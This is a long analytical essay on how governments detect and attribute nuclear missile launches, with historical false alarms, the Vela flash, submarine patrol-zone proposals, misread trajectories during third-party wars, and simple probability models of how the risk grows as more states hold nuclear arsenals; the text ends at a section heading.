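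In the film *A House of Dynamite*, American satellites miss the launch, a floating radar in the Pacific picks up the missile in flight, and officials cannot tell who fired it. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who studies missile technology, rejected this premise in an interview for Hitchcock's *Hollywood Versus Reality and What A House of Dynamite Gets Right* (2025): "It's not correct that we wouldn't know where it was launched from." Current American satellites observe at wavelengths that cloud does not absorb. Postol thinks they would detect a launch within seconds of ignition and locate it to within about a kilometre.

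Jeffrey Lewis told Hitchcock that six of these satellites have overlapping views, two more sensors travel in highly elliptical orbits, and each sensor repeats its scan every few seconds. He very much doubted that all of them would miss a launch unless a cyberattack or some other shared failure had disabled them. He noted that a commander in the film appears to have two-sensor confirmation, which would mean that the satellites had detected the missile.

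The record of earlier satellites supports the two experts. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the previous generation of American satellites could detect a launch anywhere on Earth, and reportedly detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Scuds are small, short-range missiles, so an ICBM should be easier to see. The article describes the satellites' most important work as assuring leaders that nobody had launched anything. Global coverage also helps with attribution, because a government can rule out the countries where its satellites saw no launch.

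The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is ‘A House of Dynamite’ Realistic?* (2025) goes further than Postol, stating that the origin of such an attack would be "known instantly" if the radar system worked properly. This is fair for a missile fired from North Korean or Russian soil, although satellites would identify the origin before radars did. But the missile in the film seems to come out of the ocean, which Lewis conceded "does raise the question of who did it". A satellite can locate a launch to within a kilometre, but if the launch is at sea, the location may not show which country fired the missile.

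### When the launch point is at sea

During the Cold War, a nuclear missile fired from a submarine would almost certainly have come from the Soviet Union or a NATO country. Singer (2017), who directed an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, notes that more than two alliances may now have such submarines, and nothing limits where they patrol. A warning system could quickly tell a ballistic missile from a cruise missile, but analysts would have to rely on small differences in flight to tell apart two countries' ballistic missiles fired from the same waters. Singer thinks these differences would be hard to detect in the time available, even if governments agreed to keep their missiles distinguishable and let inspectors check.

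Knowing where submarines are could help trace a missile launched at sea to the right country. Lewis cites credible reports that the US Navy trails foreign missile submarines. If it were following all but one of them when a missile was launched from the sea, suspicion would fall on the one it had lost. But the Navy does not publish how many it follows, and foreign crews try to evade pursuit. Losing track of a submarine also wouldn't prove that it had launched the missile, and if the Navy had lost two from different countries, a president would have to choose between them.

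An extra nuclear state therefore confuses attribution most when it deploys missile submarines, because it becomes a suspect in any launch from waters they could have reached. A new arsenal of land-based missiles gives satellites another place to watch, but a launch from there identifies its owner.

### What each extra suspect costs

Suppose that several countries could have fired a missile, and analysts initially suspect each equally. Evidence from the missile's flight is four times as likely if the true launcher fired it as if any other candidate did. With *n* candidates, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the true launcher of 4/(4 + *n* − 1), which is 80 per cent with two candidates, 57 per cent with four and 36 per cent with eight. With eight candidates, the evidence still favours the right country over each of the others, but a government acting on it alone would have to assume that it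 had probably identified the wrong one.

More clues help if they are independent. Their odds multiply, so two clues of the same strength give odds of 16 to 1 against each rival, and three give 64 to 1.

| Candidates | One clue | Two independent clues | Three independent clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 4 | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| 8 | 36% | 70% | 90% |

A nuclear state would seldom need to suspect all eight others. Many missiles lack the range to reach a distant target, and a launch from land usually leaves one candidate. The bottom row of the table is closer to a worst case, in which a missile has come from the open sea or nobody saw where it came from. Clues are also less independent than the table assumes. If one satellite supplies both the launch point and the record of the engine burn, a fault in it could make both wrong.

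Analysts would also suspect some countries more than others from the start. Suppose they give a known enemy a 90 per cent chance of being responsible and divide the other 10 per cent equally among seven countries. One of the seven fired the missile, and the flight data point to it by the same four to one. On these figures, analysts would still put the chance that the enemy was responsible at 86 per cent, and the chance that the true launcher was responsible at less than 6 per cent. Political context speeds up attribution when the obvious suspect is guilty, but it can outweigh correct technical evidence when that suspect is innocent, which is the danger Herman Kahn saw in having an obvious suspect.

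### What Russia can see

The reassuring answers about the film apply to American sensors. Russia's satellites are fewer, and even specialists have trouble counting the ones that work.

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites watched for missiles against the background of space, so they had to hold precise positions. Their successors, the Tundra satellites, can apparently look down at the Earth. The full Tundra network should have ten satellites. Podvig's status page, *Early warning*, estimates that four could cover all likely launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take all ten.

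Russia had four working Tundra early-warning satellites in January 2024. Podvig's *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (March 2025) suggested that one had since stopped working. He thought the other three might still cover launch areas in the northern hemisphere, though perhaps not very reliably. *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (December 2025) lowered the estimate to perhaps one working satellite, because two more had stopped making the regular manoeuvres that correct their orbits. The last one also seemed to have missed a manoeuvre due in November.

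Podvig reconsidered within weeks. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he explained that he had judged the satellites by the number of orbits they complete each day, which is a good test for the old type but perhaps not for the new one. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell had looked at the longitude where each satellite reaches its highest point. That longitude had hardly changed for four satellites, including the one Podvig had written off in March. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four had begun drifting west together around September 2025, in what looked like a planned move, and that they were transmitting much as before. Podvig called these arguments "fairly convincing". He still thought a healthy satellite in such an orbit should make regular corrections, and the four satellites' paths did not look to him like those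 of a healthy network.

The condition of Russia's ground radars is also uncertain. Podvig's *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) reported that Ukrainian drones had apparently damaged both warning radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024. He did not know whether they were working again, although his status page lists them as operational. A radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, but there was no clear evidence of damage. At Olenegorsk, whose radar tracked the Norwegian rocket in 1995, he could not tell whether the old radar was still running or the new one had started.

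Podvig is not alarmed by the satellite losses, because Russia relies on satellites much less than the United States does and managed without a working satellite network for some years after 2015. His reasoning is a sound answer to the fear that Russia would fire in panic without its satellites, but it is less reassuring about attribution. Satellites can show that no missile left another country's silos, and radars cannot. If Russian officers traced a radar track back to a point in the ocean, they would have fewer ways than the Americans to check the result.

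A government with neither satellites nor long-range radars may learn of a missile only when it explodes. It would then have to ask a better-equipped government who fired. Pakistan would have little reason to trust India's answer, and few governments would accept an answer from a country that was itself a suspect.

### The Mediterranean launch of September 2013

In an earlier case involving the Armavir radar, a state located a launch point, but the public did not know who had launched. At 10:16 Moscow time on 3 September 2013, the radar detected two objects on a ballistic path that began over the Mediterranean, about 100 km north of Benghazi in Libya, and led towards the sea's eastern shore. According to Podvig (2013), they were apparently a missile body and its separated warhead.

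The launch came at a very bad time. The United States had accused Syria's government of using chemical weapons on 21 August and had moved warships into the eastern Mediterranean for a possible strike, which President Obama had just asked Congress to approve. Russia, which opposed the strike, announced that its radar had detected a launch and that President Putin had been told.

Auner reports in *Israel Tests New Ballistic Missile Target* that Israel first said it knew of no launch. Some hours after the detection, it admitted firing a Silver Sparrow, a target missile that imitates an Iranian one, to test its missile defences. An aircraft had released the missile, so nobody could identify its owner from a launch site on land. The Pentagon acknowledged providing technical help and denied any connection with Syria. Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, warned Israel not to "play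 with fire". His ministry argued that a longer flight along the same path could, under certain conditions, have reached Russia's borders.

The danger in those hours is easy to overstate. Podvig writes that the Russian military quickly learned that the missile threatened nobody and most likely knew of the test beforehand, since Israel had notified air traffic controllers. Moscow also had a political reason to make the episode sound dangerous. But the General Staff's command centre, which controls Russia's nuclear forces, did go on high alert. The missile was also new, and earlier Sparrows had flown too low for the Russian radar to detect, so the radar's operators had no record of a similar flight.

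Supporters of American plans for long-range missiles with conventional warheads argued that other countries would recognise these missiles as non-nuclear because they would follow different paths or launch from known sites. Podvig replied that this assumes everyone will understand the circumstances and reason calmly, and that the Israeli test had just shown how a harmless launch could happen during a crisis. He thought Moscow was unlikely to answer a missile from somewhere in the ocean with a nuclear strike, but he would not call the risk negligible.

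### The missile that fell in Poland

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine's power grid, a missile killed two men at a farm site in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it could have drawn the whole alliance into the war.

The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. President Zelensky of Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Poland's foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador, while the government put some military units on higher alert. Within hours, President Biden told reporters that the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary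 general both said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Zelensky at first still insisted that it was not Ukrainian.

The type of missile was misleading. It apparently belonged to the S-300 system, a Soviet design that both Russia and Ukraine used, so correctly identifying the wreckage as Russian-made did not show who had fired it. Trajectory data from allies who had been watching the area closely for months corrected the mistake. The case involved no nuclear weapon and no pressure to retaliate within minutes, but the first public answer was still wrong, and correcting it took longer than an ICBM's flight.

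Nuclear missiles are less widely shared than air defence missiles, so this confusion is less likely with them. It could still arise between states that have bought or copied each other's designs, and it would be worse if a government wanted its missile to look like another country's.

### An attack from China that was a training exercise

On 13 January 1978 a Soviet radar site reported a Chinese missile attack. Podvig writes that the site's commander had run the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting senior Communist Party official how the system worked. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

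*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list published by GlobalSecurity.org, places the alarm at the Irkutsk radar, in Siberia, at 9:08 a.m. In its version, the staff were still preparing for the visit when they started the simulation. In both accounts, the computer identified China as the source of a launch, although nobody in China had launched anything.

Fourteen months later, operators mistook another practice track for a real one. This time the system reported an American missile instead of a Chinese one, because the test data contained a track from an American base to a Soviet city. Neither alarm activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

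These false alarms show that a country can be blamed as soon as a warning arrives, before any analyst has weighed the evidence. In 1978 the accusation against China was plausible because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border nine years earlier. The Soviet satellite network was not yet in official service, so officers at the General Staff had no established second kind of sensor to check whether a missile had left China.

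The Irkutsk radar detected a real Chinese missile on 30 July 1978, according to the same list. China was testing it over its own territory, aiming at the Taklamakan Desert. The Soviet computer reported an attack for 25 seconds because programmers, to save memory, had stored a simplified outline of the area to be defended that did not match the real border. The system correctly identified the country that launched the missile but misread the target, and tracking the missile slightly longer corrected the error.

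### The Vela flash

A government that waits for an explosion before it retaliates hopes that investigators will then identify the attacker. That can take a long time, as one unexplained flash shows. At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The signal seemed to come from somewhere in a 3,000-mile area that included parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans, according to the National Security Archive (2006).

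President Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979), a memorandum from the US Director of Central Intelligence, assumed there had been a nuclear explosion and considered whether it was a secret test by South Africa, Israel, India or Pakistan, or a joint test by South Africa and Israel. It also mentioned the possibility of an accident and a suggestion that the Soviet Union might have had reasons to test in secret.

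Suspicion fell first on South Africa, which was close to the area and had built what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. That suspicion was probably wrong, or at best half right. John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer for nuclear proliferation, recalled at a 2019 meeting that the agency's first report had put too much weight on South Africa. He doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for the only device it had designed. Anna-Mart van Wyk, a South African historian at the meeting, thought there was enough uranium but agreed that the country had no complete device to test. Cohen and Burr report both views in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*.

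Investigators then looked for other traces. Aircraft searched for fallout and found none, but they had set out several days late, a delay that the former energy official John Deutch called "chillingly bad". A report of radioactive rain in New Zealand turned out to be wrong. American eavesdroppers intercepted nothing useful. The best supporting evidence was underwater sound, which the Naval Research Laboratory traced to near the Prince Edward Islands, South African islands in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean.

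A White House panel under the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. It suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the report a "whitewash". Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, explain why the White House might have welcomed doubt. Naming Israel would have endangered the peace treaty Carter had negotiated between Israel and Egypt, and could have obliged him to impose sanctions.

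Later research favours a nuclear test. Wright and De Geer (2017) found that a meteoroid was a much less likely explanation than the panel had assumed. De Geer and Wright (2018) argued in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that radioactive traces and the underwater sounds supported a small nuclear explosion. Many of the former officials at the 2019 meeting believed that Israel had carried out a test, but Richard Muller, who had served on the White House panel, put the chance of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". The US government has never officially settled whether there was a test or named a country responsible.

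An attack would be easier to trace than a secret test. Someone testing in secret can set off a small device over an empty ocean, but a bomb on a city would leave a great deal of debris for laboratories to examine, and usually a missile track. Investigators can learn the type of weapon and its materials from the debris, but they can use it to identify a country only if they have something to compare it with. A president whose country had lost a city would also face immediate demands to name the attacker, whereas Carter's officials had reasons to avoid naming anyone.

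### Keeping submarines apart

To make launches at sea easier to trace, Singer proposes keeping different countries' nuclear-armed submarines in different waters. If a missile then came from a place where a country's submarines could not have been, investigators could rule that country out immediately. By the arithmetic above, ruling out four of eight initially equally likely suspects would raise confidence from 36 to 57 per cent without any better data about the missile.

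In the most elaborate version, which Singer describes, each participating country would have a zone near its own or a friendly coast, perhaps the Gulf of Mexico for the United States or the South China Sea for China. A line of underwater sensors would surround the zone, and only that country could collect information there that might expose submarines. The country's missile submarines could also patrol a larger area beyond the zone, where other countries would agree not to trail them. International monitors would watch the outer boundary, and waters free of nuclear weapons would separate one country's area from the next.

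The hard part is proving that a submarine has stayed inside its area without revealing where it is. Singer proposes a sealed, tamper-proof navigation device on board that would release a little information, perhaps once a day. A drone could carry this information away from the submarine before transmitting it. Inspectors would also monitor ports to check the devices and record which vessels carried nuclear missiles.

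A daily message could not clear a country of suspicion during a missile's half-hour flight. During that time, a government would have to rely on the boundary sensors, which need to detect every crossing by very quiet submarines. The sealed record would be much more useful afterwards, when an accused government could open it to show that its submarines had been elsewhere. The scheme therefore suits countries that intend to wait before retaliating.

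Singer's proposal also has a drawback, which follows from Lewis's argument. The US Navy can now help identify a launcher because it trails foreign submarines, and Singer would have it stop doing so inside the patrol areas. The United States would give up a method it controls for one that depends on other countries' honesty. Russia and China might find this more appealing, since it would make their submarines safer.

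Patrol zones could help someone frame a rival. If everyone believed that only Chinese submarines patrolled a certain area, a foreign submarine could slip in and fire a missile that would look Chinese. China's neighbours might also object to a Chinese zone in the South China Sea, where several of them have claims. A country with short-range missiles could not reach its targets from a zone near home.

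Singer expects some countries to refuse at first, but he hopes that remaining under suspicion after any anonymous launch would persuade them to join. That incentive is weak for a government that values its submarines because nobody knows where they are. He concedes that nothing about the plan would be easy and that studies of the verification technology would have to come before any negotiation. A smaller agreement that kept missile submarines out of a few shared waters would need far less monitoring and would still shorten the list of suspects for a launch from those waters.

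## What a warning system sees when several states fire at different targets

A government can correctly identify who fired a missile and still be wrong about where it will land. That mistake is easiest to make when other countries are at war, because many missiles from more than one country may be in the air at once, and some will pass over or near countries that are not fighting.

### How a predicted impact area shrinks

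How far a ballistic missile travels depends mainly on its speed and direction when its engines stop. Until then, an observer can tell roughly which way it is heading but not how far it will go, so the possible landing points may stretch over thousands of kilometres. This is why a Soviet missile launched from the Kurile Islands could briefly seem to threaten Oregon before landing in Kamchatka. Once the engines stop, gravity determines most of the remaining path, and an observer can use radar to calculate where the missile will land.

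The calculation is very sensitive to speed. On the path that needs the least fuel, a missile flying 8,900 km, about the distance from Montana to North Korea, has to reach roughly 7 km per second. A 1 per cent error in measuring that speed moves the predicted impact point by about 350 km.

A radar calculates the missile's speed from its positions at different times. Suppose for simplicity that it uses only two positions, each measured to within 1 km.

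| Time between the two positions | Error in speed | Uncertainty in distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 140 metres per second | 700 km |
| 1 minute | 24 metres per second | 120 km |
| 2 minutes | 12 metres per second | 60 km |

Real radars do better because they take many measurements, but they still need time. An opinion article, Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*, estimates that a Russian radar at Moscow would have to track a missile for one or two minutes before issuing an alert.

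A boost-glide weapon rides up on a rocket and then steers through the atmosphere to its target instead of coasting. The National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008), which Congress requested, concluded that other countries could not be certain of such a weapon's target until it hit.

### An American missile bound for North Korea

American ICBMs fired from Montana at North Korea or China would cross Russia. Joshua Pollack, who edits a journal on nuclear proliferation, drew the paths by eye in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Deterrence and the Revenge of Geography* (2017), and the geometry supports them. If we ignore the Earth's rotation, the shortest route from Malmstrom Air Force Base to Pyongyang runs over western Canada, Alaska and the Bering Sea. It reaches the Russian Far East about halfway and crosses a corner of north-eastern China near the end.

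The route also passes within about 150 km of Vladivostok, the headquarters of Russia's Pacific Fleet. A missile aimed at Vladivostok would leave Montana in almost the same direction, and its final speed would be only 2 per cent lower. At an acceleration of four times gravity, the difference amounts to less than four seconds of thrust, so an observer who saw only the exhaust would struggle to tell the two flights apart. The simple radar in the table could tell them apart after a minute of tracking, but not after ten seconds.

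If the United States fired an ICBM at North Korea, Russian leaders would learn about it in stages. A working satellite could report within minutes that a missile had left an American ICBM field, but an attack on Russia would begin the same way. In Podvig's 2006 estimates for such an attack, a second sensor would confirm it 10 to 17 minutes before impact. If the timing were similar on a half-hour flight to North Korea, the missile would by then be close to Russia or already over it. The National Research Council expected Russia to establish "in a few minutes" that a missile aimed at a third country would not land on Russian soil, because Russian operators have watched hundreds of tests and space launches. That is plausible, but with a target so near the border, those minutes would fall in the second half of the flight.

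Russia would also need to know why the United States was firing. If Russian sensors had missed a North Korean launch, the American reply would seem unprovoked. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Eyes North Korea* (2009) lists some odd Russian statements about earlier launches. In July 2006 most governments counted seven North Korean missiles, while the chief of Russia's General Staff said there might have been ten. In April 2009 Russia's foreign ministry announced that North Korea had put a satellite into orbit, but the US military reported that it had fallen into the Pacific.

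The disagreement continued after Russia announced in December 2016 that its radar coverage was complete. According to C4ISRNET's *Russia's radar shortcomings are a US problem now* (2018), Russia's foreign minister did not acknowledge until December 2017 that North Korea had any ICBM, and then accepted only the larger of the two types it had tested. Podvig told The National Interest (*Could a North Korean ICBM Test Trigger a Nuclear War*, 2017) that this had nothing to do with the radars' abilities, though he had no good explanation for it. Even if the reason was political, officials who deny that North Korea can reach America will find it harder to believe that America is responding to a North Korean attack.

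The United States could avoid sending missiles over Russia by launching them from submarines, but the submarines would have to be in the right place. Pollack estimates that a submarine from the base in Washington State would have to sail at least 2,500 nautical miles before its missiles could hit North Korea without crossing Russia, and almost 4,500 before they could cover nearly all of China. Basing submarines in Hawaii would remove most of the 2,500-mile journey. Another advantage of not having to strike within the hour is that a president can choose a flight path that does not alarm other countries.

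### Interceptors that fly towards Russia

If North Korea attacked the United States, Russian radar might detect American interceptors before any retaliation. Defense One's *If North Korea Fires an ICBM* (2017) reported that the United States expected to have 44 interceptors by the end of 2017, 40 of them at Fort Greely in Alaska. They carry no explosives and destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Officers might fire four or more at each incoming missile. The interceptors would fly toward Russia to protect the American mainland, and any that missed would keep going. Pollack thought they would meet a missile bound for the West Coast above the Russian Far East.

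Jeffrey Lewis argued in The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a US-Russia Nuclear War* that a Russian radar operator under great stress might mistake an interceptor for an ICBM. Podvig, who was less worried, told The National Interest that a launch from Alaska would probably set off an alarm, but that the Russian system was built to handle such surprises and that Russia did not plan to launch on warning in peacetime. Radar tracks would also lead back to Fort Greely, which has no ICBMs. Podvig's reassurance is convincing for an isolated interception but weaker for a nuclear war between the United States and North Korea, when Russia's peacetime plans might no longer apply.

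According to Pollack, Robert Gates disclosed as defense secretary that Moscow also feared the United States could secretly put nuclear warheads on interceptors it planned to base in Europe. Thomas Karako, a missile-defense specialist in Washington, told Defense One that Russians do not honestly see the Alaskan interceptors as a serious threat to their deterrent. Both accounts may be right, because Russia could mistake an interceptor for part of an American attack even if it could never stop a Russian one.

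The interceptors could instead chase the warheads, mostly over Canada. George Lewis, an arms researcher at Cornell University, thought a later interception might be more accurate, because the interceptor and warhead would approach each other more slowly. Pollack objected that a late shot would probably be the only one, whereas an early miss would leave time for a second attempt from California. He suggested new silos in Greenland, from which interceptors would come down in the Pacific.

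### Why many tracks produce mistakes

Suppose that North Korea fired ten missiles and the United States fired four interceptors at each. Russian officers would have 50 tracks to sort out, even before any American retaliation. If they had a 1 per cent chance of assigning each track to the wrong launcher or target, and the errors were independent, they would have about a 39 per cent chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^50). With 100 tracks, that chance would rise to about 63 per cent.

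Most of these mistakes would be harmless, because it makes little difference to Russia whether a missile is heading for Seattle or Portland. If only one mistake in ten made a missile appear to threaten Russia, the chance of at least one such mistake among 50 tracks would be about 5 per cent.

Real errors would be correlated, because the same radars, software and officers would handle many of the tracks. A miscalibrated radar would misplace every missile it followed. The simplified border map that made the Irkutsk computer misread a Chinese test in 1978 could have caused the same mistake about any missile landing near that part of the border. Officers who had already decided that the United States was attacking might also interpret every doubtful track as part of that attack.

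The next table compares independent errors with two kinds of shared error, keeping the 1 per cent chance for each track.

| How the errors are related | Chance of at least one wrong track | Wrong tracks when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 independent | 39% | Usually one |
| Five groups of ten, each right or wrong together | 5% | Usually ten |
| All 50 right or wrong together | 1% | Fifty |

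Shared causes make mistakes rarer but much larger. The chance of ten or more wrong tracks out of 50 is less than one in ten billion if errors are independent, but one in twenty if the tracks fall into five groups whose tracks are wrong together. The 39 per cent figure therefore overstates the chance of a mistake and understates how bad it could be, since officers can more easily dismiss one stray missile than ten that seem to be coming together.

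### The dispute over conventional Trident

In the 2000s the US Defense Department wanted to be able to hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour without using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the department planned to put conventional warheads on two of the 24 Trident missiles aboard each of a dozen submarines and keep nuclear warheads on the other 22. No outside observer would have been able to tell whether a launched missile was conventional or nuclear.

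Congress rejected most of the $127 million requested for 2007, largely because it worried that another country might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. The department asked for $175.4 million for 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Warheads for Long-Range Ballistic Missiles*. Congress refused that request too and instead put $100 million into research on a range of fast-strike weapons.

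An observer could make several mistakes about such a missile. The National Research Council distinguished between Russia mistaking a strike on a third country for an attack on itself and Russia mistaking a non-nuclear strike on its territory for a nuclear one. Acton (2013), in *Silver Bullet?*, called the first mistake "destination ambiguity". He added "target ambiguity", in which, as Foreign Policy In Focus explains, a state believes its nuclear forces are under attack when the real target is its conventional forces.

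In Satellite Today's *Other Militaries May Fear U.S. Sub-Launched Missile Could Blind Radars*, Theodore Postol warned that even a missile headed for another country might worry Russia if it passed overhead, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude can disable radars. Calculating the impact point would not rule out such an attack, since a warhead meant to blind radars would explode long before reaching it. Podvig, speaking at the same event in 2006, also warned against underestimating the chance of a misunderstanding. He sounded more worried than he would in 2017, but Russia rebuilt most of its warning radars between those years.

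The National Research Council committee, whose members included Paul Bracken, disagreed with Congress and wanted to fund tests of the missile. It thought Russia would be very unlikely to believe that the United States was starting a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. Even if Russian leaders did believe it, they would have every reason to wait, because so few missiles could not significantly weaken their ability to retaliate. The committee thought this would hold even if Russia feared an attack on its warning system. This is a good answer to Postol as long as Russian leaders trust their mobile missiles and submarines to survive an attack without warning.

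The committee conceded that the danger would be greater if the target were in Russia or China, and found it hard to imagine a case where such a strike would be worth the risk. It also observed that partial information is more dangerous than none or a full picture. The concern is a country with a satellite that detects a launch but no radar good enough to predict where the missile will land.

The committee was less troubled by the deceptive trajectories the US Navy has developed, which make it difficult to trace a missile back to the submarine that fired it. These trajectories protect the submarine, but they could also mislead a bystander trying to work out whose missile it was.

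### Wars that a third party starts

Strategists call a nuclear war between two states "catalytic" if a third state sets it off. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea was familiar enough for an academic journal to publish Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* in 1962.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already distinguished mischief by a third party from accidents and false alarms, but in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) he thought all of them led to war in the same way: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A provocation works only if the victim fires before finding out who was responsible. If one state can safely wait, its rival knows this and has less reason to rush.

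Schelling also summarised the war in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and Egypt answers British and American threats by bombing Washington. With only minutes to decide, the Americans mistakenly retaliate against Russia. That mistake could happen without a plot if several attacks came in quick succession and left too little time to sort them out. A war between the United States and North Korea could draw in Russia in much the same way, although neither side would want it to.

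Deliberate catalytic war is harder to bring about. The plotter would need an attack that both victims noticed and neither could trace, and if the plan failed, it might face retaliation from a much stronger country. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable, but argues that new technology has made it more plausible. The plotter no longer needs a nuclear weapon. In one of his invented scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Modern War Institute), a group attacks the computers of two rival states and makes each believe the other did it. In another, hackers plant an AI-generated video of one country's commanders planning a first strike.

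His real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious. The minister only made a threat on social media, and there was time to correct the mistake.

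A forged video could start or worsen a crisis, but it could not make a radar report missiles that aren't there. An intruder in the warning network might be able to do that. Johnson thinks such an intrusion is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, although AI could make it easier. No catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party triggers a nuclear war between other states, has ever happened. Singer says that just being able to start one could help a small nuclear state resist pressure to disarm.

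### The drone strikes on Russia's warning radars

A third party can also make a false alarm more dangerous by damaging the sensors that would show it was false. The clearest case is the May 2024 attack in which Ukrainian drones apparently hit both radars at Armavir. Those radars detect missiles from several directions, including the Indian Ocean.

An article in Responsible Statecraft describes an American Trident missile fired at Moscow from waters west of India on a fairly low path. It would arrive in 18 to 19 minutes. The Armavir radars would detect it after about six minutes, but without them, radars at Moscow would not detect it until the eighth or ninth minute. If tracking takes one or two minutes before an alert, Russian leaders would have 10 to 12 minutes left with Armavir working and 7 to 10 without it. The article's own estimate of the time for a decision is six or seven minutes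 at most.

By these figures, the strikes shortened Russia's warning of an attack from one direction by two or three minutes. That matters when the whole decision takes minutes, but the article's claim that the world may have come closer to a nuclear catastrophe goes beyond its evidence. The article gives no evidence that Russia prepared its nuclear forces to fire. It also assumes that Russian satellites watch only the American ICBM fields, whereas Podvig estimates that a few working satellites could cover all likely launch areas.

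Destroying warning radars is what a country might do just before a nuclear attack, so Russia also had to consider whether Ukraine had acted alone. The war with Ukraine was an obvious and less alarming explanation for the strikes. The article argues that the radars posed no threat to Ukrainian aircraft, drones or missiles, because low-flying objects stay below their horizon. If so, Ukraine gained little militarily, and Russian officers would have found its motive harder to guess.

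An anonymous attack on the sensors would be more confusing. In *Blundering into a nuclear war in Ukraine*, a fictional scenario from the campaign group Nuclear Threat Initiative, hackers who work for no government take Russian satellites offline during a war in Ukraine and cause false alarms. Russia's president concludes that the United States is attacking. The story isn't evidence, but it combines a damaged warning system with an unknown attacker, two problems that planners usually treat separately.

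### Whether bystanders would be fooled

The best reason to doubt that a distant war would spread by mistake is that a few missiles do not look like an attempt to destroy a large arsenal. According to the National Research Council, Russian spokesmen said they knew the 1995 Norwegian launch was not an American attack because of its small scale.

This reassurance has limits. Forty interceptors are more than a handful, and an American attempt to destroy North Korea's arsenal could involve many more missiles. China would also have had more to fear from a small attack, because its arsenal was much smaller than Russia's, but in 2008 it had almost no means of detecting a distant launch. Since then it has gained warning sensors whose data it could misread, but its arsenal has also grown, so a few missiles now threaten it less.

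A war elsewhere changes how officers interpret what they see. Suppose officers detect an American missile that could still land in either Vladivostok or North Korea. On a quiet day, to use invented figures, the chance of an American launch at Russia is one in a million and at North Korea one in 100,000, so the officers would put the chance that the missile was meant for Russia at about 9 per cent. If a Korean war raised those figures to one in 10,000 and one in ten, the chance that the missile was meant for Russia would fall to about 0.1 per cent. An attack on Russia would be 100 times more likely than before, but a launch at North Korea would be 10,000 times more likely.

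That explanation works only if the missile could plausibly be heading for the war zone. If one strays off course, or a faulty track seems to end near Moscow, officers can't attribute it to the war with North Korea, and nothing offsets the hundredfold rise in suspicion. Interceptors are harder to explain because they would fly towards Siberia rather than Korea. Officers would have to recognise them as interceptors or know that a North Korean missile was coming the other way.

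War also puts more weapons on alert, and more of the people in charge of them are tired. Bunn, citing Sagan, argues that accidents are more likely to happen, and to escalate, during a major crisis. Schelling saw a further problem in returning to normal, because whichever side stands its forces down first is briefly exposed to the other.

There is little direct evidence of how bystanders would behave. Bunn calls the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. No other nuclear state joined in. But neighbours can hit each other without firing over anyone else's territory, so that clash is little evidence of how bystanders would behave in a war fought across the North Pacific.

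## How the risk grows with the number of arsenals: the models and the arithmetic

Each new nuclear state could misread, or be misread by, every existing one. With *n* nuclear states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form 1 pair, five form 10, nine form 36 and twelve would form 66.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of risk, even though it grows faster than the number of states, as a simple calculation shows. Bunn warns that even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over the long term. For illustration, suppose that each pair that matters has that chance (0.1 per cent) of an accidental war every year, that the chance never changes, and that the pairs are independent. With *k* such pairs, the chance of at least one accidental war in 50 years is 1 − 0.999^(50*k*).

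| Pairs that matter | Chance of an accidental war in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 36 | 83% |

All three rows could describe today's nine nuclear states. They differ only in how many of the 36 pairs could go to war by accident, and that difference alone raises the risk from about one in twenty to more than four in five.

### Which pairs drop out

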